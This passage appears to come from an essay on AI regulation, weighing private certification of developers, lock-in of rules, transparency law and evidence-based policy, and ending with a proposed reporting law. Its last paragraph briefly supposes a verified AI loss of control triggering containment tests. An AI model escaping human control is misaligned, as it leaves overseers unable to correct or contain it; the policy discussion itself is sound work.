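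Dean Ball gives the most developed version of this argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He doubts that a central regulator could keep up with models that developers update almost weekly. He proposes that government instead license several private bodies to certify developers, with the bodies competing on methods and cost. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several approaches could run at once, so one body's mistake would not bind every developer. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball proposes safeguards against that, but even if they worked, victims of misuse would lose their claims against certified developers.

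The lock-in argument is less convincing for duties that powerful firms dislike. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that a federal spending programme has a 1 percent chance a year of ending in its first decade, so about nine in ten last ten years. But the EPA's methylene chloride rule lasted little more than two years, and several carbon limits never took effect. A bad AI rule would be most likely to survive if some group profited from it, such as licensed auditors or large developers shielded from new competitors.

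Disclosure can become locked in too. *Transparency's Ideological Drift* (Pozen, 2018) shows that American reformers in the early twentieth century, and again in the 1960s and 1970s, wanted openness to strengthen regulators. In recent decades, its advocates have more often presented it as a way to reduce the need for regulation. This gives some support to the fear that a transparency law will become a ceiling on regulation.

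Calls to wait for evidence have a similar problem, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such calls to delay rules, and that AI regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan nearly agree, since they think the main task for now is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks. The two sides differ mainly over what to do once the evidence arrives.

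A reporting law could state which findings would add duties and which would ease them. For example, a verified loss of control could trigger mandatory containment tests, and three clean audits in a row could cut a developer's audits to one every two years. Only verified results should count towards easing the rules, because a lack of reported incidents might just mean that companies had stopped reporting them. If the verified record stayed clean for years, lawmakers would be right to keep the law as a disclosure mandate.
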